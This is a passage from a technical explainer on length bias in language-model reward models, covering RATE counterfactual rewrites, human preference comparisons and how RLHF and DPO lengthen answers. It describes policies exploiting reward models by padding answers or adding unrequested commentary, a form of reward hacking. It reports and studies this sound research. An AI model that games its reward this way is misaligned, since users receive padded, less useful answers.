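### Newer reward models and better data

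More recent reward models still learn shortcuts of this kind, even from carefully collected data. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, whose guidelines made length only a tie-breaker, and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies the style of each. The longer, more heavily formatted answer is correct in the easy pairs and incorrect in the hard pairs.

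*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives results on the same test for reward models from the same Qwen3 family, trained on a much larger collection of pairs that people and AI models filtered together.

| Base model | Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HelpSteer3 | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
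| Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The smaller HelpSteer3 model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so it often scored elaborate wrong answers above plainer correct ones. The Skywork models did far better on those pairs and about the same on the easy ones. Better data is the most likely reason, though the two teams' training methods also differed. Even the Skywork models were more than 20 points less accurate on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. RM-Bench varies formatting along with length, so it doesn't show how much of this gap is due to length.

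Liu and colleagues also tried to give less weight to the pairs that teach the shortcut. To find them, they stripped surface features from the preferred answers and looked for the pairs whose scores changed most. Calculating the weights once, after a short warm-up, reduced the smaller model's overall accuracy from 69.0% to 67.7%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. A pair that is harmless early in training can reinforce a shortcut later, so a dataset is difficult to clean fully in advance.

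In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's earlier data and found that when only one answer used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then took four reward models trained on this data and tested them on answers rewritten to exaggerate one of five features, including length. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The average covers very different features, but it shows that a reward model can clearly prefer something that people, if anything, slightly dislike.

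Some newer results show only a mild dependence on length. For *PIKA* (2025), a set of synthetic training data, a reward model chose the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It chose the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The study reasonably concludes that length was not the main factor in the choices.

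Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and penalize long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one, then replaced the correct answers with wordier versions, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have gone too far. Discarding too many of the comparisons that the longer answer won would have this effect, as in the balanced example above. The penalty may also be partly justified, since a small language model wrote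 the wordy versions and a solution to a school problem rarely needs 477 words.

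## Testing whether reward models pay for words or for content

Longer answers are often better in other ways, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length itself raises the score. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change only the length of an answer, which is difficult, and then score it again.

### How a correlation can mislead

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem using a small, accurate classifier that scores how positive a film review is. They treated it as a reward model, and had good reason to think it ignored length. They drew several samples of about 9,000 reviews each. In one sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In later samples, length and positivity were more and more closely correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative review was short.

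The obvious way to measure the effect of length is to subtract the average score of the short texts from that of the long ones. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. Although the classifier was the same throughout, the estimate was large once the samples became lopsided. In the most lopsided sample, comparing long reviews with short ones meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones.

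The opposite mistake is also possible. If helpful answers in a dataset tend to be long, a reward model that responds only to length will seem to reward helpfulness. A developer who used it to train an assistant would get longer answers that were not necessarily more helpful.

### The quantity to measure

Suppose every answer counts as either long or short, with some cut-off between them. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be the long version of an answer and Y(0) the short version, identical in every other respect. If R is the score, the average treatment effect (ATE) of length is

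ATE = average of [ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

The average treatment effect (ATE) here is the effect of extra length on the reward model's score. The naive estimate compares different answers, while the ATE compares longer and shorter versions of the same answer to keep other differences from affecting the result.

Researchers can also take this average over only the answers that started out long, to measure how much reward they would lose if shortened, or only those that started out short, to measure how much they would gain if lengthened. Reber and colleagues found that these two figures can differ substantially. The gain for short answers is more relevant to unprompted content, because it measures the reward for adding to an answer that may already have been sufficient.

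Each answer exists in only one version, so making a counterfactual pair requires writing a second. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter and change nothing else.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

GPT-4o also removed stray HTML tags from film reviews and turned casual forum posts into tidy, slightly formal prose. If a reward model gives tidy prose higher scores, the rewritten answer will score higher partly for that reason.

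In this invented example, a reward model gives a short answer without typos 6 points, adds 0.5 if the answer is long, and subtracts 2 if it contains typos. The original answers contain typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite | Effect of length from one rewrite | Effect of length from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
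| Short, with typos | 4.0 | 6.5 (long) | 6.0 (short) | 6.5 − 4.0 = +2.5 | 6.5 − 6.0 = +0.5 |
| Long, with typos | 4.5 | 6.0 (short) | 6.5 (long) | 4.5 − 6.0 = −1.5 | 6.5 − 6.0 = +0.5 |

Comparing the original with one rewrite makes length seem either five times as valuable as it is or harmful, depending on which answer the researcher starts from. The two errors cancel here because there is one short answer and one long one, and both have typos. They won't cancel if the data contain more short answers than long ones, or if the short answers have more typos.

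RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) solves this by rewriting the rewrite back to the original length, then comparing only the two rewrites. GPT-4o wrote both, so neither has typos, and the difference between their scores is the true 0.5.

### The estimator and its two assumptions

Write Re(y, long) for the result of asking the model to make answer y longer, and Re(y, short) for the reverse. The estimated effect of length is then

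- for an answer that started short: R(Re(y, long)) − R(Re(Re(y, long), short))
- for an answer that started long: R(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(Re(y, short))

The average over all the answers estimates the ATE.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They divide an answer's properties into three groups: its length (W); properties that rewriting preserves (Z), such as topic and language; and properties that rewriting may change (ξ), such as spelling and tone.

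1. The score is a sum of two parts, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ). A typo therefore costs the same number of points in a long answer as in a short one, whatever the topic.
2. Every rewrite draws its spelling, tone and so on from the same distribution, whatever text it starts from. GPT-4o's output sounds like GPT-4o whether it was lengthening a text or shortening one.

Let b be the average value of B(ξ) for text that GPT-4o has rewritten. For an answer that started short, the expected scores of the two rewrites are

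long rewrite: A(long, Z) + b

short rewrite: A(short, Z) + b

Subtracting one from the other removes b and leaves A(long, Z) − A(short, Z), which is the effect of length on that answer. With a single rewrite, the subtraction compares text in the original's spelling and tone with text in GPT-4o's, so the effects of spelling and tone don't cancel. In the film review experiment, the RATE estimate stayed close to zero while the naive one grew.

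The second assumption is questionable for length in particular. A model that shortens a long answer and then expands it again cannot restore the facts it dropped, so it has to pad the answer or add new facts. It also can't lengthen an answer without changing anything else, because the extra words have to mean something. In one printed example, a forum post lists "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. GPT-4o's longer version explains that the drives come in various sizes, and its shortened version of that text still contains an explanation that was not in the original post.

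Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction determines which property they measure. In their experiments, "length" means whatever GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer text, and some of that is explanation.

### The same arithmetic on real scores

Reber and colleagues list ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that people wrote for strangers on Reddit. ArmoRM was one of the leading reward models of 2024. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

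| Original answers | Original | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 108.9 | 138.0 (long) | 133.9 (short) |
| Four long answers | 123.0 | 114.5 (short) | 114.4 (long) |

These scores give three different estimates of the effect of length:

- The naive estimate is 123.0 − 108.9, or 14.1.
- With one rewrite, the effect is 29.1 for the short answers and 8.5 for the long ones, an average of 18.8.
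- With two rewrites, it is 4.1 for the short answers and about zero for the long ones, an average of 2.0.

The short answers gained 25 points when GPT-4o lengthened them and then shortened them again, so rewriting itself accounts for most of the 29-point length effect estimated from a single rewrite. The long answers lost 8.5 points when GPT-4o shortened them and then lengthened them again, perhaps because it had dropped facts that it couldn't put back. Eight answers are too few to establish how ArmoRM treats length, but they show how much the choice of method can matter. Using one rewrite instead of two also gave very different estimates in the full ELI5 data.

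### What RATE found for three reward models

Reber and colleagues compared the naive and RATE estimates for three reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in 2024:

- For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive estimate overstated the length bias. Much of the bias that people had attributed to this model may have come from their test data.
- OffsetBias, a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, had lost what remained of the preference for length. It had also started to penalise complexity.
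- ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

These results don't show that FsfairX is free of bias, since OffsetBias still had some to remove. But they cast doubt on any measurement of length bias that relies on correlation alone, including the correlations that Singhal and colleagues found in their 2023 reward models. A better test need not be expensive, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

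The quality of the rewrites is a bigger obstacle. When the original text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, and the researchers had to add an instruction not to. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks rewrites more systematically by having two AI models grade each one from 1 to 10 on whether it changes the intended feature and preserves the rest. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so its grades may be too high.

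### Wordier answers, judged by people as well

RATE can measure how much length affects a reward model's scores, but not how much it should. To estimate that, Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed counterfactual pairs to people. They took 100 one-sentence questions that users had asked chatbots, and had GPT-4o answer each one, lengthen its answer, and then shorten the longer version. They paired the lengthened answer with the shortened one. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie.

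Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average. By majority vote, people chose it 33.7% of the time.

The human figure is 30 of the 89 pairs in which a majority chose one of the answers. With so few pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. People's preference for the shorter version is therefore fairly secure, but the reward models' preference for the longer one is barely distinguishable from no preference. The 26-point gap between people and reward models is better established than the reward models' bias alone.

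People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so only 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous votes. That is about 16%, compared with the 25% expected if each vote were a coin toss, although some of the dissenting votes may have been ties. As a group, people leaned towards the shorter answers, but many of the pairs must have been close.

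The researchers made the shorter text in each pair by abridging the longer one, so it may keep the best of what GPT-4o had added. This makes the comparison closer to a test of wordiness than of information, though the two texts can still differ in information. In the example printed by Bharadwaj and colleagues, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The longer version calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification", but it also adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes of activity a day, which is new and possibly useful.

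The study's best-known figures are averages over five features, only one of which is length. Across all five, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The correlations given earlier for this study are also averages over features, and results differ widely from one feature to another. Reward models chose the answer with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. For length, the figures to use are 60.1% and 33.7%.

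Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and on vagueness, meaning that an answer touches on many points without saying much about any of them.

### Wordier solutions to mathematics problems

Quality is easier to keep fixed in mathematics, because a short solution and a long one can both reach the right answer. For the test on school problems mentioned earlier, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, attempt each problem 100 times. For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect attempt, and the two kinds were about equally long on average. The same model then rewrote the correct attempt to add explanation, context and more detail at each step.

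The reward models compared the concise and wordy solutions separately with the incorrect one, not with each other. The last column of the table gives the correlation between length and score on a different test, RewardBench 2, which covers a wide range of prompts.

| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when concise | Chose the correct solution when wordy | Correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 |
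|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% probably reflects a preference for long text rather than a grasp of mathematics. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was wordy. Skywork-Qwen-8B dropped by 13.9 points, so it must have scored the wordy solution below the concise one on at least 13.9% of the problems. This is good evidence that newer reward models can lean towards concise solutions, at least in school mathematics.

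This result is weaker evidence that reward models penalise padding, since the instructions asked for explanation and context. A small model that nearly triples the length of a solution may also introduce errors, which a reward model should mark down. Fein and colleagues used only one rewrite, but the problem that RATE corrects should be less serious here because the same model wrote both the original solutions and the rewrites.

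The same four models have positive correlations between length and score on RewardBench 2, so the last column alone makes all five models appear to reward length. The two results are compatible if longer answers on RewardBench 2 tend to be better, or if prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts and compared only answers to the same prompt, the correlations averaged just 0.10, ignoring sign. Singhal and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt, but found much stronger correlations in their main reward models.

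### Answers with more detail

In an older experiment that seems at first to contradict this, described in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer prompts in three ways: normally, concisely with only the most important points, and in detail with every relevant aspect. They scored the answers with ten reward models in common use at the time. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

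For nine of the ten reward models, the score rose more from concise to normal answers than from normal to detailed ones. FsfairX, whose length bias earlier measurements may have exaggerated, was typical. Its average scores were −1.4 for concise answers, 1.8 for normal ones and 2.7 for detailed ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a detailed answer that scored 0.9 higher than a normal one would have about a 70% chance of being preferred.

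These are not counterfactual pairs. GPT-4 wrote each answer from scratch, so a detailed answer could cover points that the normal one left out. Hu and colleagues see this as the explanation. They propose that the quality an evaluator finds in an answer is roughly the sum of two parts:

- desirability, which does not depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity;
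- information mass, or the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with its length.

In a test with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 didn't reward length on its own. An answer repeated three times, which tripled its length without adding information, lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost by a wide margin.

They also had GPT-4 write answers within set ranges of length, which the judge then compared with its normal answers. Those averaged 364 words.

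| Average length | Share of comparisons won against normal answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The benefit stops somewhere between 700 and 900 words. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent.

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, but people made similar choices. The 25 participants, who all worked in technology or research, preferred the detailed answer to the normal one 61.6% of the time and the concise answer only 10.8% of the time. People in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred the shorter text, but they were comparing a text with a shortened version of itself, while the participants here were comparing answers that contained different amounts of information. The two results are compatible because a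 person can reasonably want more information and still want it expressed in fewer words.

The experiments show that both parts affect the judge's choice, but not that the two add up, so the theory is less precise than it looks. Information mass is an entropy, a statistical measure that does not depend on whether anyone wanted the information. The sentence "Rice is a staple food in much of Asia" would increase it, even in an answer to a cook who had asked only about freezing leftovers.

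### Padding and detail can earn different rewards

Most of these results make sense if reward models score padding and detail differently. The evidence that they favour a wordier version of much the same content is modest. The figure was 60.1% in one experiment, the effect was small for some models under RATE, and in mathematics there was a penalty instead. The evidence that they favour answers with more content is stronger, at least for the reward models of 2024. FsfairX, for example, has a smaller length bias than people had thought but clearly favours detailed answers.

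The mathematics results are the main exception, because the newer models penalised added explanation there as well. This may be because more explanation adds little once a solution to a school problem has reached the right answer, whereas an open-ended question nearly always has another aspect to cover. The newer models' training may also have led them to reward detail less in general. Scoring the three versions used by Hu and colleagues with current reward models would help to decide between these explanations.

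A better test would vary the type of added text while holding its amount fixed. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) does this for a score meant to measure how much a reply contributes to a conversation. It lengthens real answers by the same proportion with repeated points, irrelevant material, or new material that bears on the question. Repetition and irrelevant text barely changed the score, while new, relevant text raised it considerably more. The score is not a reward model, but the same design would work for one. For the question about freezing rice, the three additions could be a second statement that freezing is fine, the remark about Asian diets, and the warning about the toxin.

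Even that design would not measure whether the user needed the added content. A paragraph on how freezing affects the texture of starch may be new, relevant and accurate but of no use to a cook who wanted a yes or no. A reward model that scores an answer higher for including such a paragraph is responding to content, so it has no length bias in the sense that RATE measures, but it would still teach an assistant to volunteer explanations. Removing length bias can therefore leave the incentive for unprompted content in place.

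The distinction matters more during optimisation, because the policy can raise its reward by adding either detail or padding. The policy can always produce padding, but it may lack the knowledge needed to add good detail. A bonus for padding too small to show up clearly in a test on 89 pairs could still affect the policy.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) gives an example from creative writing, where reward models sometimes favour a piece that ends with commentary explaining or praising it. Such redundant explanation, which nobody had requested, made up 22% of the length of the average response from a policy trained against a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The figure was 10% for a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and 4% for a policy trained with a reward model that compares answers in writing before judging them. The training algorithm also differed between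 the two policies, so the type of reward model may not account for the whole difference.

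## What optimisation against the reward does to answer length

A length bonus too small to show up clearly in a test of the reward model can still double the length of an assistant's answers. This follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

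### How a small bonus moves the average

This example is idealised, and its numbers are invented. The starting model's answers to a prompt average 100 tokens, and their lengths follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30. The reward rises by 0.005 points per token, nothing else that affects the reward is related to length, and β is 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer 10 tokens longer than an equally good one would win only about 51% of comparisons.

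For an answer of length L,

starting probability ∝ exp(−(L − 100)² / 1,800)

factor from the reward = exp(0.005 × L / 0.04) = exp(0.125 × L)

new probability ∝ exp(−(L − 212.5)² / 1,800)

The 1,800 is twice the variance, which is 30², or 900. The new lengths follow a normal curve of the same width, but its mean has moved from 100 tokens to 212.5. In general,

increase in mean length = bonus per token × variance of length / β

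which here is 0.005 × 900 / 0.04 = 112.5 tokens.

Halving β doubles the increase. The spread of the starting lengths has a stronger effect, because the increase is proportional to the square of their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 15 tokens instead of 30, the mean would rise by only 28 tokens, since the starting model would write few long answers whose probability the reward could raise. In the original example, the extra length adds 0.56 points of reward and 0.28 points of KL penalty, a net gain of 0.28 points.

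Unlike in this example, answer lengths in real training rarely follow a normal curve. If the number of long answers fell more slowly, halving with every additional 20 tokens, while the factor from the reward grew about twelvefold over the same 20 tokens, longer answers would always end up more likely than shorter ones. Only a limit on length would then stop the growth. Answers would grow less if the bonus for length faded, as it did beyond about 100 tokens in the reward models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

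Training also can't reinforce long answers until the policy samples them. The starting model in the example would write an answer of 212 tokens or more about once in 11,000 attempts, so the policy can only reach that length gradually, as training makes slightly longer answers more common and the policy then samples longer ones still. Developers usually stop training well before the policy reaches the theoretical optimum.

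### How much longer answers became in 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained policies against the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models described earlier. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, with β at 0.04. They built the policies on Llama 7B, so the results are dated, but they analysed the effect in unusual detail.

| Mean length in tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
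|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (after SFT) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The test cut off every answer at 256 tokens. The Stack average was 257, so nearly every answer hit the limit, and the true increase may have been much larger than the table shows. The WebGPT average is also close to the limit. During training on WebGPT, the limit was only 156 tokens, so in the test the policy wrote answers longer than any it had been rewarded for. It seems to have learned not to stop early, rather than to aim for a particular length.

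Training against a reward model did not always make answers longer. When the researchers trained a policy against their harmlessness reward model, whose scores tended to fall with length, the answers did not get longer, though they began to look strange in other ways.

### How much of the reward came from length

The policies' rewards rose, but a policy can raise its reward by writing longer answers or by writing better ones of the same length. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges. Within each group, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

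An invented example with two groups shows how this works:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% of answers, reward 1.0 | 20% of answers, reward 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Trained policy | 20% of answers, reward 1.1 | 80% of answers, reward 2.1 | 1.9 |

The overall reward rises by 0.7, but by only 0.1 among answers of similar length. About 14% of the gain is therefore unrelated to length, and the rest comes from writing long answers more often.

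The real figures were

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement came with longer answers. But the trained policy and the starting model rarely wrote WebGPT or Stack answers of similar length, so those comparisons rest on the few length groups with many answers from both. A policy trained with a stronger KL penalty stayed closer to the original lengths, which allowed a better comparison. The shares of the improvement not accounted for by length were then 15%, 57% and 19%, which does not change the general finding.

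The token limit may partly explain the high share on Stack. Answers there were already long, so the policy had little room to gain reward by lengthening them. The measure also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a longer answer received a higher reward because it covered an important point, the gain is still attributed to length.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignored what the answers said:

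reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. A panel of 12 simulated annotators made from OpenAI models compared the policies trained on this reward with the starting model. As a further check, the unchanged starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the longest was kept.

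| Win rate against the starting model (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With about 500 prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Optimising against the reward learned from many comparisons worked no better than optimising against a formula that counts tokens. On WebGPT, it also produced answers with almost twice as many tokens for the same win rate.

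The length-only policies did more than lengthen their answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the unchanged model was longer than the length-only policy's but fared worse. An unusually long draft from the unchanged model is probably one in which it rambled or repeated itself, and selecting that draft doesn't improve the writing. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference during training. It would heavily penalise repetitive text, which is unlikely under the starting model, so the policy had to lengthen its answers in more natural ways, such as adding description. Without the KL penalty, answers were longer but won less often on the same two datasets, which fits this hypothesis.

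The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators might have preferred long answers regardless of quality. If length alone had been enough, choosing the longest of eight answers should have won easily on every dataset. It did so only on Stack, where all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and win rates of 57% to 59%, so a preference for length could explain the entire improvement there. A simple preference for length can't explain the results on the other two datasets, but the annotators may still have favoured longer answers when the extra text read well.

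The longest-of-eight figures also allow a rough check of the formula for the increase in mean length. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers was 41 tokens above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. The trained policy gained about 0.006 points of length-related reward per extra token. From these values, the formula predicts an increase of about 130 tokens, which matches the actual increase. But on RLCD the same calculation predicts about 800 tokens, and the actual increase was 35, so the match on WebGPT was mostly luck. The formula is more useful for explaining what makes answers longer than for predicting their length after 150 to 200 steps of training.

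### Attempts to slow the growth during training

If length grows because the policy moves far from its starting point, a stronger KL penalty should slow it. Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, β, to 0.12. Separately, they subtracted a running average from the rewards and divided by a running standard deviation, which amounts to changing β. In a third experiment, they replaced any answer more than 24 tokens longer than roughly the starting average with another answer from the same batch, so that no update would encourage long answers.

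| Mean length in tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long answers omitted | 127 | Training failed | Training failed |

All three changes worked well on WebGPT, but the stronger KL penalty made no real difference on RLCD, and no change brought answers back to their starting length. Omitting long answers did not remove the incentive for length, because the longest remaining answers still tended to receive the highest rewards. On WebGPT, the average answer length ended slightly above the cut-off of about 124 tokens. On the other two datasets, the reward stopped rising, which suggests that the policy had few ways to increase its reward other than by writing longer answers.

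The simulated annotators chose the modified policies over the standard one between 41% and 49% of the time. Some of this loss may be due to the annotators' own preference for longer answers.

Changing the reward model had a larger effect on Stack. A policy trained against the reward model with balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and the annotators preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. Adding mismatched answers to the reward model's training data controlled length less well. It weakened the correlation between length and reward on RLCD, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard RLHF. The reward bonus per token drives the increase, and a weaker correlation does not necessarily reduce that bonus.

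### Why combining reward models does not remove the bias

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy trained against one reward model often didn't improve when scored by another trained on the same data, because it had learned to exploit the first model's errors. Averaging helped, especially when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs, but not with errors that all the models shared.

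In the idealised example, suppose that five reward models each give a bonus of 0.005 points per token and make their own random errors. Averaging reduces the random errors but leaves the bonus at 0.005, so the best policy still writes answers averaging 212.5 tokens. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of reward models grows, the best policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward, including any bias they share. This explains the earlier result that all five of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models turned a slight preference for longer summaries into much longer summaries.

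### How DPO makes answers longer

Standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't search for answers that a reward model overrates. DPO still lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD, though by less than RLHF did.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this effect more closely in Pythia 2.8B, a small and already old model. The preferred answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, while the averages in a dataset of summaries were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO turned these slight differences into answers that were about twice as long on average, longer even than the preferred ones. Smaller values of β led to longer answers, as the formula predicts. In one run, answers were almost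 twice as long as the SFT model's before training had covered a tenth of the data.

DPO treats the following quantity as the reward for an answer:

β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) identifies this sum as a source of length bias. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, in good and bad answers alike. Before multiplying by β, the log-probability of a 50-token answer rises by 1 and that of a 150-token answer by 3. The policy then fits the raters' choice better if they preferred the longer answer, and worse by the same amount if they preferred the shorter one, although it has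 learned nothing about quality. A dataset in which the longer answer usually wins will therefore push training consistently towards such increases.

When the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one, DPO raises the probability of each token that continues past the point where the rejected answer ended. It also lowers the probability of the marker that ended the rejected answer. These changes can carry over to other prompts, making the policy less likely to stop and its answers longer.

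Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO would favour long answers even if the preference data did not. A long answer has a much lower probability than a short one, and they show that the DPO objective is more sensitive to a given change in the lower probability. Training should therefore mainly raise the probability of the longer answer when it is preferred and lower it when it is rejected, with little effect on the shorter answer. This asymmetry is not a convincing explanation on its own, because it appears only when changes are measured in the probabilities themselves. The objective responds equally to changes in the two log-probabilities, which are closer to what training adjusts. The researchers did get answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's by giving less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the end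 of the shorter one, which is better evidence that the extra tokens have too much influence.

### Whether the sum or the data matters more

The sum over tokens can explain only part of the increase in length, since the annotators' preference for longer answers is also in the data. SamPO, the method introduced with the 2024 analysis of the sum, samples tokens from the longer answer so that the same number are counted from both. This should fix the problem if the sum is the main cause, but in *BA-DPO* (2026), which used preferences from human annotators, SamPO produced longer answers than DPO at both model sizes tested.

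Training on data that favour short answers shortens the model's answers. In one experiment in *Style-Debiased DPO*, the preferred answers to multiple-choice questions were much shorter than the rejected ones, although both gave reasoning before the answer. DPO reduced the average answer from 28 words to 15, and SamPO reduced it to 2. According to the paper, DPO had this effect because making the long rejected answers less likely also made the policy less likely to state its reasons.

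Some developers now divide the sum by the number of tokens in the answer. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, does this and describes the change as removing the length bias. In the example above, both answers would then gain 0.02 points, whatever their length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same version of DPO for an OLMo 2 model from the Allen Institute for AI. Even with this correction, DPO can learn to favour longer answers if raters consistently chose them, through features such as extra sections or a later ending.

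Park and colleagues instead attribute the growth to extrapolation, in which the reward goes wrong on unfamiliar text. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained policy's own answers. This difference is consistent with extrapolation, but part of the correlation is built into the measure. A policy's own answers consist mostly of tokens that training made more likely, so each additional token tends to add to the implied reward. Longer answers would therefore score higher even if the policy had no preference for length. The doubling of answer length is much stronger evidence of extrapolation than this correlation.

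### Answer length in recent models

Newer experiments show that preference training can also shorten answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares a dozen training methods on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with two different starting models:

| | Mean tokens before DPO | Mean tokens after DPO | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
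| Model after SFT only | 1,254 | 921 | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Finished assistant | 580 | 533 | 37.6% | 54.0% |

The win rates are against an early version of GPT-4. In both cases, DPO made the answers both shorter and much better. A model that writes 1,254 tokens and almost always loses may often be failing to stop, in which case learning to stop would make its answers both better and shorter. Length also depended on the training method. Starting from the same SFT model, one method produced answers averaging 516 tokens and another 1,588.

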